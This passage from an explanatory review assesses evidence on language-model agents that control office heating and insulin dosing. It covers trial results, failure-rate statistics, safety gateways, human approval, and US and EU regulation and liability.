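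One person classified all the studies. Because the review includes only peer-reviewed work, it misses recent preprints and any unpublished failed trials. For example, it doesn't count Joo and Kim's 14 live runs at the South Korean air-drying plant. Even so, the published evidence from working buildings comes from very few sites.

#### The Office-in-the-Loop trial

The office in both papers is a 322 m² room in Yokohama with seven heating and cooling units and an average of 18.6 people. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial there from 15 January to 8 March, with a break of about two weeks in the middle. Every two hours during the working day, GPT-4 received temperatures, sunlight, estimated power use and the workers' comfort votes. For each unit, it output either a suggested setpoint or an instruction for the operators to switch the unit off. The system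 sampled ten answers each time and used the most common one.

Operators checked the settings, and people entered them by hand. In the stages above, this was an advice trial.

| Condition | Electricity per day | Discomfort score |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode, fixed at 23 °C | 82.40 kWh | 1.180 |
| GPT-4 | 42.92 kWh | 0.869 |
| GPT-4 with a description of the office map | 53.58 kWh | 0.874 |

The discomfort score is the root mean square of votes from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), so lower is better. GPT-4 alone used 47.9% less electricity than the baseline and improved comfort.

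The baseline was easy to beat because it held 23 °C all day, whereas GPT-4 could lower the setpoints and switch units off. On 7 March, GPT-4 began with all seven units set between 20 and 22 °C and ended with only three running, at 20 °C. A timer and a lower fixed setpoint might have saved much of the same energy, but the trial didn't test them, so it doesn't show how much of the saving required a language model.

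The trial was also short. Sawada and colleagues' confidence intervals imply 29 days of data. GPT-4 ran without the map on 13 of them, and the published averages suggest that the baseline ran on only about five.

Each extra degree outdoors cut electricity use by about 6.4 kWh a day. After adjusting for outdoor temperature and the number of people, the researchers estimate that GPT-4 alone saved 49.5 kWh a day (95% confidence interval 41.4 to 57.6). This is more than the unadjusted difference of 39.5 kWh, so weather doesn't explain the saving. But they did not assign the days at random, and neighbouring days in a room that holds its heat are not fully independent.

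The comfort result is weaker. According to the paper, members of the lead author's department at Mitsubishi Electric took part. If they knew which controller was running, their expectations may have affected their votes.

The trial gives almost no evidence about limits because the permitted range of 18 to 26 °C was part of the prompt and the operators served as the gateway. Sawada and colleagues don't report how often the operators changed a setting, the figure that would help most in deciding whether to let the agent write settings directly.

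#### Newer simulations

More recent controllers do well in simulation. In ThermoLLM, Bhatt and colleagues gave a language model a map of how the rooms and equipment are connected and a short history of recent conditions. The model ranked first in all six combinations of climate and season that they tested. The ranking combines energy and comfort in one score, so it doesn't show how bad the worst hour was. Bhatt and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for not testing whether a model performs consistently across repeated runs.

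In *Hierarchical Control Framework Integrating Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a language model trained on a building's past operation to list the acceptable fan speeds for each room, and a reinforcement-learning controller to pick from the list. In a simulator calibrated to a seven-room office, a standard comfort formula predicted that 7.3% of people would be dissatisfied under this system, compared with about 12% under the most comfortable ordinary reinforcement-learning controller and 16% under the best language model working alone.

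A language model writes this list, so a mistaken list can allow a bad command, even though it may look like the permitted set *A(s)*. The list also reflects what past operators did, including their bad habits. A gateway with fixed limits would still have to check the chosen speed.

### What the glucose simulations show

Li and colleagues compared five language models with conventional controllers on 212 simulated three-day tasks. Their score, from 0 to 100, gives 50% of the weight to time in a narrow target glucose range (72 to 144 mg/dL), 35% to avoiding low glucose and 15% to keeping glucose steady.

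| Controller | Decides every | Overall score | Low-glucose part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 minutes | 73.54 | 97.29 |
| OpenAPS | 15 minutes | 71.19 | 96.45 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 60 minutes | 70.58 | 97.93 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 minutes | 68.61 | 97.25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 minutes | 67.15 | 96.65 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 minutes | 66.25 | 96.80 |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 beat OpenAPS overall. The other four models did worse than OpenAPS because they kept glucose in the narrow band for less of the time. All five were slightly better than OpenAPS at avoiding low glucose, although they made a quarter as many scheduled decisions. A clinician who cared most about avoiding low glucose might prefer GPT 6.1 Sol.

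The lead of 2.35 points is small, and the results table gives no margin of error. The 212 tasks are variations on 32 designs, so they are not independent tests. The agents' prompt also included the scoring objective, so a fair comparison requires tuning OpenAPS for the same narrow band. The averages cover only completed episodes. A hospital's own test should count an incomplete episode as a failure, because a patient whose controller stops still needs insulin.

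The tasks are deliberately difficult, with missed meals, illness and faulty equipment, and no controller receives meal reports. The scores therefore reflect performance during rare problems more than on ordinary days.

#### An agent with a conventional controller underneath

The case for combining an agent with a background controller is promising but rests on three simulated patients, with one three-day run for each arrangement:

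| Case | Background controller alone | Agent alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping slow meals | 71.77 | 80.56 | 85.19 |
| Recovery from stress | 79.12 | 80.22 | 82.75 |
| Eating again after illness | 67.67 | 74.67 | 74.51 |

The combination clearly beat the agent alone in two cases and roughly matched it in the third. No patient's glucose fell below 70 mg/dL in any of these runs, so they don't show whether the background controller would prevent lows that the agent causes. A useful next test would make the agent fail mid-episode.

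#### LLM-T1D's failure rate

Sarkar tested LLM-T1D in a simulator that the FDA accepted in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of some insulin treatments. A "failure" means that glucose fell below 40 mg/dL or rose above 600, either of which is a medical emergency. These are the results for the better of two language models:

| Patients and controller | Time in range | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
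| Adults: conventional therapy | 69.8% | 0.35% |
| Adults: reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 2.79% |
| Adults: LLM-T1D | 73.5% | 1.60% |
| Adolescents: conventional therapy | 70.2% | 0.00% |
| Adolescents: reinforcement learning | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Adolescents: LLM-T1D | 64.3% | 1.48% |

LLM-T1D failed less often than the reinforcement-learning controller it imitates. But its failure rate in adults was more than four times that of conventional therapy, and in adolescents it did worse than conventional therapy on both measures. LLM-T1D had a harder task because it had no warning of meals, whereas conventional therapy received a carbohydrate estimate 20 minutes before each one. This helps explain the gap, but the emergencies would be just as dangerous.

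The origin of the numbers is unclear. A note under the results reads "Data synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites an earlier paper on the reinforcement-learning method. Each age group had ten simulated patients with 100 one-day scenarios each, for a total of 1,000 days. The 0.35% failure rate can't be a share of those days, because it would equal three and a half days, so the percentages must measure something else or come from other runs.

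Sarkar suggests that turning doses into text smooths out the reinforcement-learning controller's extreme commands. But the safety layer might explain the lower failure rate equally well. Sarkar doesn't report a run without that layer, or how often it intervened, so the results can't distinguish the two explanations.

### How many event-free days show that a failure is rare

The earlier estimate for injuries used an upper limit of 3/*T*, and the same rule works for days. If each day independently carries a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* days is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

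(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Event-free days | 95% upper limit per day | Roughly one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | month |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 9 years |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2,700 years |

A record of 1,000 patient-days without an emergency is compatible with a rate of about one emergency per patient per year. Showing that the rate is below one in a million patient-days takes about three million patient-days without an emergency, such as 1,000 patients followed for more than eight years. If one emergency occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million patient-days.

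The days also have to be independent, and they seldom are. Following ten patients for 100 days each provides 1,000 days of data, but from only ten people. If the agent is dangerous for one patient in 20, there is a 60% chance that a group of ten includes nobody at risk. LLM-T1D's simulated adults have the same limitation, because running more scenarios doesn't add patients.

The Office-in-the-Loop trial ran GPT-4 for about 24 days with up to five rounds of decisions a day, or at most about 120 rounds. Even if none of the suggestions was dangerous, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of dangerous suggestions would be about 2.5% per round.

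Simulation can supply more days, but an agent that decides hourly would have to make 72 million decisions to cover three million days. The result would also apply only to the faults the simulator includes.

Testing the limits separately reduces the burden. Suppose the agent runs for 1,000 days in shadow mode without a dangerous request, which gives an upper limit of 0.3% a day. A test program then sends the gateway 3,000 dangerous commands, chosen to represent what the agent might send, and the gateway stops them all. Its failure rate is therefore below about 0.1%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a dangerous command gets through on at most

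0.003 × 0.001 = 0.000003,

or three days in a million. (Because the calculation combines two 95% limits, the confidence is somewhat lower, but at least 90%.) The program can send its 3,000 commands in an afternoon.

As with any two layers of protection, this calculation would be invalid if a single fault, such as a faulty sensor, could make both fail, so the test commands must include cases with faulty readings.

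### Retesting after the model changes

These results apply only to the version that engineers tested. Neubauer and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without notice, which makes published results hard to reproduce. The agent running in a building could therefore differ from the one that passed the tests.

A different model can behave very differently in the same system. DiabAgent does slightly better than OpenAPS with Claude Opus 5.5, but would do worse with any of the other four models. Sawada and colleagues replayed records from their trial through newer models and estimated that OpenAI's o1 would have used about 5% less energy than GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15% more. The estimate is rough because it is based only on which units were on and assumes that each one matters equally.

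A single model can also give different answers to the same input. For some of the models in that replay, the middle half of the suggested temperatures spanned about 2 °C. A retest should therefore run each record several times, or the engineer may mistake ordinary variation for the effect of an update.

The operator should use a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and log the version with every command. If the version changes unexpectedly, the gateway should return the agent to shadow mode and let the conventional controller take over.

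The amount of retesting depends on what changed:

- **The model, the prompt or the agent's tools:** repeat the replay and the fault simulations, then spend a period in shadow mode. By the rule of three, 300 independent cases without a failure show a failure rate below about 1%.
- **The gateway or its limits:** repeat the worst-case commands, including those that the old version handled correctly.
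- **A sensor, pump or valve:** check the simulator against the new equipment before relying on its results.

As with a separate interlock, the tests of a separate, unchanged gateway remain valid when the model changes.

An agent's notes can also change its behaviour while the model stays the same. In a week-long simulation of six patients by Li and colleagues, the agent averaged 71.1 when it lost its notes each night and 78.7 when it kept them, reviewed each day and planned the next. A false note could presumably do comparable damage, so tests should include an agent with weeks of notes, some of them wrong. The operator should also be able to restore an earlier version of the notes.

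In December 2024, the FDA finalised guidance on planned changes to AI software in medical devices. The guidance lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

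Such a plan could suit an insulin agent whose manufacturer retrains its own model on new data and releases each new version only if it passes stated tests. It fits poorly with a hosted model that another company may alter at any time, because the manufacturer can't describe or test a change it doesn't know about. To use the plan, a manufacturer will probably need to control which version of the model its agent runs.

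## Deciding which choices to leave to the agent

For each decision, the designer has to ask whether the agent's judgment would be useful, as well as how much harm a bad choice could do. A conventional controller already opens a chilled-water valve correctly, so giving that job to an agent would only add a new way to fail, even if the agent passed every test.

### Five tests

- **Can harm be undone?** Reversing the command may not be enough. Returning a fan to its old speed doesn't remove germs that have already reached the corridor.
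- **Is there time to notice?** The harm must take longer to develop than people or software need to detect the bad choice and correct it.
- **Can an engineer specify the safe actions?** Every command in the permitted set *A(s)* should be tolerable, and the gateway should be able to calculate that set from its own readings.
- **Does ordinary language help?** Some decisions depend on a complaint, a work order or a patient's message, which conventional controllers can't read.
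- **Does a simpler controller already do the job?** If so, the agent has to do measurably better to justify the extra risk.

The tests for reversibility, time and safe actions limit how much authority the agent can have, and the tests for language and simpler controllers show whether there is a reason to give it any. The ratings below are a starting point, and a site may have good reasons to use different ones.

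| Decision | Harm reversible? | Time to notice? | Safe actions clear? | Language helps? | Simpler controller enough? | Agent's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an alarm | Usually | Usually | No command to limit | Yes | No | Acts alone |
| Rank repair requests | Mostly | Hours or days | Yes | Yes | Partly | Proposes an order that staff can change |
| Reset an office temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Acts within an envelope |
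| Choose the supply-air temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little | Usually | Acts within an envelope if it beats the existing controller |
| Start another chiller | Partly, because starts cause wear | Minutes | Yes | A little | Yes | Advises |
| Change isolation-room pressure | No | No | Yes, but almost no choice remains | No | Yes | Has no command |
| Reset a boiler after a safety trip | No | Not reliably | No, someone must find the cause | For diagnosis | No, it needs a person | Explains only |
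| Ask a patient for a meter reading | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a daily cap | Yes | Partly | Acts alone |
| Put a pump in exercise mode for two hours | Usually | Usually | Yes | Yes | Partly | Proposes, and the patient confirms |
| Give an insulin bolus | No | Often not | Partly | Sometimes | Usually | Has no command outside a clinical trial |

The office temperature is the best candidate for direct control by the agent. Mistakes develop slowly, the limits are easy to write, and a message such as "forty people are coming at two" contains useful information. The same command would need a different rating in a room that stores medicines, so the designer should rate each command according to where it takes effect.

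For the insulin bolus, it is only partly clear which doses are safe, because the right cap depends on the patient's sensitivity to insulin. Exercise mode is easier to allow because it reduces insulin briefly and then expires, but repeated use could leave the patient with too little insulin.

### Levels of authority and a minimum package

Neubauer and colleagues define four levels of responsibility for language models in building control:

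| Level | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Recommends, and a person decides and acts | Suggests setpoints that operators enter by hand |
| Reviewed | Produces code, a report or a set of parameters, which a person reviews before use | Drafts a new start-up schedule |
| Autonomous, low risk | Sends commands that take effect immediately where little is at stake | Changes a comfort setpoint |
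| Autonomous, high risk | Sends commands that directly affect safety, without human oversight | Shuts down a boiler in an emergency |

None of the 66 studies in the review used the highest level. Four used the low-risk autonomous level, and none of those four included a formal safety analysis.

One agent can have several levels at once. In the same building, it might change office temperatures by itself, advise on chillers and have no command for isolation rooms. The gateway should therefore store a level for each command.

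Whatever the role, the review recommends a minimum package of six safeguards:

- The model draws on trusted documents, equipment data or logs from that building.
- A person reviews any output that bears on safety before it takes effect.
- Fixed safety constraints operate outside the model.
- A fallback controller or operator override works even when the model is unavailable.
- The system logs prompts, retrieved sources, outputs and overrides.
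- Engineers evaluate the model on the specific task with real building data before deployment.

The package doesn't mention security, so a designer should also check where the model's input comes from and validate its output, as the review recommends elsewhere.

### The case for keeping agents advisory

Neubauer and colleagues argue that language models help most when the hard part is interpreting scattered information, such as cryptic sensor names, old manuals and maintenance logs. When the inputs are clean numbers and the goal is stable, conventional methods are usually a better default. Even in the control study they consider closest to real operation, which used a simulated hospital chiller plant, the gain over an expert baseline was only 1.9%.

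They also warn that a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. In one study they discuss, extra training raised a model's accuracy at identifying faults in air handlers from 29.5% to nearly 100%. The model could still be wrong about the causes, and it needed separate training for other types of equipment. An operator who trusted its explanation might repair the wrong part.

An agent that only advises still provides most of the benefit of a language model's ability to read documents. It can explain what a conventional optimiser is doing, translate an operator's request into settings and suggest slow adjustments, while the optimiser stays in control. In one such design, each model call cost between 1.3 and 3.2 US cents.

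The argument has two weaknesses. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the most common models in the review, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do. Neubauer and colleagues also acknowledge that the advanced conventional methods they prefer have seldom been tested in real buildings either. But a better model doesn't make up for missing field trials, and they say their classifications reflect present evidence rather than permanent limits.

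### The case for letting an agent act

Fixed rules respond only to the events their designers included. DiabAgent's simulations show how an agent might handle other events. In one episode, a 39-year-old woman skips breakfast and lunch and exercises for long periods without reporting any of it. The agent confirms a low reading of 67 mg/dL with a meter and gives 12 g of carbohydrate. When her glucose keeps falling although little insulin is active, it suggests unreported exercise as a possible cause and reduces the basal rate. On the third day, it reduces the rate early because her glucose has been low on both previous mornings.

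Her glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 2.55% of the episode, compared with 6.13% under OpenAPS. Li and colleagues chose this episode as an illustration, as they did the one in which the agent twice failed to recognise that a leak had returned.

Their test of different kinds of information, which includes the leak scenario mentioned earlier, bears more directly on whether language helps. Each score comes from one run, with the agent deciding every hour:

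| Information the agent receives | Leaking infusion site | Mixed exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Device data | 55.19 | 82.12 |
| Device data and meal records | 60.07 | 96.29 |
| Device data, meal records and free-text messages | 98.38 | 97.86 |

In the leak scenario, messages accounted for 38.3 of the 43.2 points gained, but in the exercise scenario they added less than 2 points, and meal records accounted for nearly all the improvement. A conventional controller can use meal records too, because they are times and amounts of carbohydrate. Even in the leak scenario, a button labelled "check infusion site" might have given some of the same information.

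The comparison that would settle this is missing. Li and colleagues tested a conventional dosing method with added rules for illness, exercise and device problems, and it scored 63.57, compared with 61.16 without the rules. But nobody reported meals, illness or exercise in that test, so the rules that depend on such reports were never triggered.

#### What evidence would change the balance

For buildings, the case for direct control would become much stronger if an agent outperformed a well-tuned conventional controller over a heating season and a cooling season, with weeks randomly assigned to each controller and few of the agent's commands refused. For insulin, the agent and a conventional controller would need to receive the same reports, entered through buttons and number fields for the conventional one. If the agent still did better over many repeated runs, a supervised clinical trial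 would be justified.

The opposite results would support keeping agents advisory. If the buttons closed the gap, the agent could translate messages into button presses for the patient to confirm, and a conventional controller could choose the doses. Frequent failures like the missed leak would also count against direct control, even if the agent scored higher on average.

### When human approval works

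Requiring a person to approve each command is a safeguard only if that person would refuse a bad one. Frequent warnings make refusal less likely, an effect called alert fatigue. Hospital staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit pump alerts in the study of 13.7 million infusions described earlier. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. As with the pump alerts, many of those overrides were probably correct.

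Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, pooled studies of clinical software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system:

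| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when given a bad suggestion. Approving a setpoint is a different task from reading a mammogram, so these percentages don't carry over directly. They are still a reason to measure how well approvers catch planted errors instead of assuming that a qualified person will notice mistakes.

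The simplest problem is often that the operator has too little time to review each request. If an operator supervises 40 air handlers and the agent makes a request for each one every 15 minutes, the operator receives 160 requests an hour, or one every 22.5 seconds. Nobody can check the weather, the room and the equipment that quickly for a whole shift.

An approver can realistically refuse a request under these conditions:

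- Requests are rare, and each can wait while the person investigates.
- The screen shows the original readings and their age, not only the agent's explanation.
- The person has a separate source to check, such as a meter or the prescription.
- The person understands what will happen if they refuse, and has the authority to do so.
- If nobody answers, the equipment goes to its safe state.

A persuasive explanation can make approval less reliable. Neubauer and colleagues note that a model's explanation of a control decision may be coherent but wrong, and that detecting the error takes expertise. For a rare, serious request, the software could ask the clinician to enter a dose before showing the agent's suggestion. A large difference between the two doses would prompt a closer look.

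#### Approving an envelope instead

A person can also approve a range of commands in advance and let the gateway enforce it. For example, a facility manager might spend an hour reviewing office temperature limits alongside the equipment documents and worst-case test results. The agent could then make thousands of small adjustments within those limits without asking for approval.

The disadvantage is that one mistake in the envelope affects every later decision. A manager who carelessly approves a single setpoint of 28 °C makes an office too warm for an afternoon, but if the manager approves 28 °C as the upper limit, the agent may return to it every day. A second person should therefore check the envelope, and it should expire if nobody reviews it.

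The two methods can be combined, with advance approval for frequent, reversible choices and individual approval for rare requests outside the usual range. Neither suits a command that could cause irreversible harm before anyone can respond, unless even the worst command in the envelope is safe.

### What US rules permit

Software that calculates a patient's insulin dose is a medical device in the United States, even if it uses a language model. The existing device classes for pumps and insulin controllers still apply, and there is no separate set of requirements for generative AI.

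In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for public comments (FDA, 2026). *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal for new requirements. Formal policy could take months or years. The discussion paper leaves open whether agents need additional evaluation and oversight.

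The FDA's discussion paper rates a function's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output could be. Advice on adjusting basal insulin gets a high rating even though the patient carries it out, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rating, and the risk may be higher when the user is a patient who can't check the answer. For agents that act, the paper suggests testing whether they stop for human checks before irreversible actions. A gateway can enforce those checks even if the agent doesn't stop.

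The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, favours this because monitoring finds failures that earlier tests miss. This makes sense when people can notice and reverse the harm. With insulin, monitoring might reveal a fault only after an overdose had injured someone.

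Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a news aggregator item, says the government is letting medical AI reach patients before proving its safety. A developer should check the FDA's own terms before assuming that this covers a dosing device.

#### Has the FDA authorised a language model to dose insulin?

As of early December 2026, no publicly known FDA authorisation lets a language model choose insulin doses. The closest case is UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes that the agency cleared in December 2025. Patients talk or type to the app, and it tells them how much insulin to take under a plan from their clinician.

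Steptoe, a law firm, reports that UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a similar division between a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service", though it never mentions a language model. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the adjustment algorithm. UpDoc's predetermined change control plan requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

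Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* finds the same arrangement in UpDoc's patents, where conventional software chooses the dose within limits approved in advance. The language model could still cause a wrong dose if it recorded a spoken "90" as "190" and nobody confirmed the number, because the software would then calculate correctly from a false reading.

MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, which seems to contradict the company's description of UpDoc. The difference may depend on whether the conversation counts as part of the regulated function. Either way, the language model doesn't choose the dose.

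Clearance also doesn't prove that patients do better. The FDA's summary for UpDoc lists usability and software testing but no clinical study. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three using outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

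#### Building safety equipment

The United States has no equivalent of FDA clearance for an agent that controls an office building, but local building, fire and boiler codes govern the equipment. The International Building Code, a model code that most states use in some form, requires control units for mechanical smoke control to have a safety listing for that purpose. An agent on an ordinary server has no such listing, so it can't run smoke control. In normal operation, it can adjust the fans used for smoke control to keep people comfortable, provided the listed controls take over when there is smoke.

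### What EU rules require, and when

The EU AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of those requirements, which would have applied from August 2026. The current dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including some critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
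| Regulated products and their safety components under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight by people who can understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Having a person click "approve" every 22 seconds would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

EU medical-device law already applies, so no one may sell an unapproved insulin agent during the delay. That law puts closed-loop treatment systems in its highest risk class, which requires an independent assessment. The European Commission may limit overlapping AI Act requirements where medical-device law gives equivalent protection.

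For buildings, much depends on whether the agent is a "safety component", which the 2026 regulation defines as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. Software intended only for convenience or performance optimisation doesn't perform a safety function. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it won't automatically count as a safety component if its failure creates no health or safety risk.

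An agent that adjusts office temperatures within a safe envelope should therefore usually fall outside the definition. One that can reverse the airflow in an isolation room may fall inside it, even if the supplier sells it as an energy-saving tool. An agent that meets the definition is high-risk only if its use or the product it belongs to is also on one of the Act's lists. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples to help suppliers decide.

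Machinery now follows a separate route, in which the Commission has to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules. These should apply by 2 August 2028. High-risk systems on the market before their deadline have a grace period until their design changes significantly. A supplier that replaces the language model should check whether this ends the grace period.

### Who answers for a wrong limit

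Suppose an insulin agent gives 6 units because someone entered a cap of 6 instead of 3. The agent can't be legally responsible, but people or companies can. Who is liable depends on the country, the contracts and how the mistake happened, and several parties may share liability.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups, whose interests here differ from developers', want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible because the makers are best able to evaluate their products. This is a strong argument for holding them responsible for faults in the model or the gateway, but a weaker one when a clinician chose the limit for one patient, unless the software hid information or made the mistake likely. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that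 the agency received hundreds of comments, so its position could change.

A practical rule is to give responsibility for each limit to whoever controls it and has the information to check it:

| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The product's default or highest allowed limit was unsafe | The manufacturer |
| A clinician entered an unsuitable cap for one patient | The clinician and hospital, and the manufacturer if a confusing screen contributed |
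| An engineer entered 81 °C instead of 18 °C | The engineer's firm, and whoever accepted the work without testing it |
| The limit was right but the gateway didn't apply it | The gateway's supplier |
| Somebody changed the ducts and nobody updated the limits | The building's operator |

UpDoc shows why the manufacturer and the clinician need separate entries. The clinician sets each patient's maximum dose, while the manufacturer sets the highest maximum the software will accept and may update that limit under its authorised plan. If the manufacturer raised the limit too far, a clinician's typing error could become more dangerous.

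The company that supplies the underlying language model usually has less direct responsibility for a dose limit. Covington notes that the FDA expects the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished product, including any model from another company. The manufacturer should therefore have a contract that requires the model's supplier to give notice of changes. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It can make a manufacturer liable for harm from defective software, including defects caused by updates under its control.

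Before the agent gets write access, contracts should name the person responsible for each limit. The gateway should record who entered the limit, who checked it, the evidence they used and the date of the next review. If the agent suggested the limit, the gateway should record that too, but the person who accepted it remains responsible.
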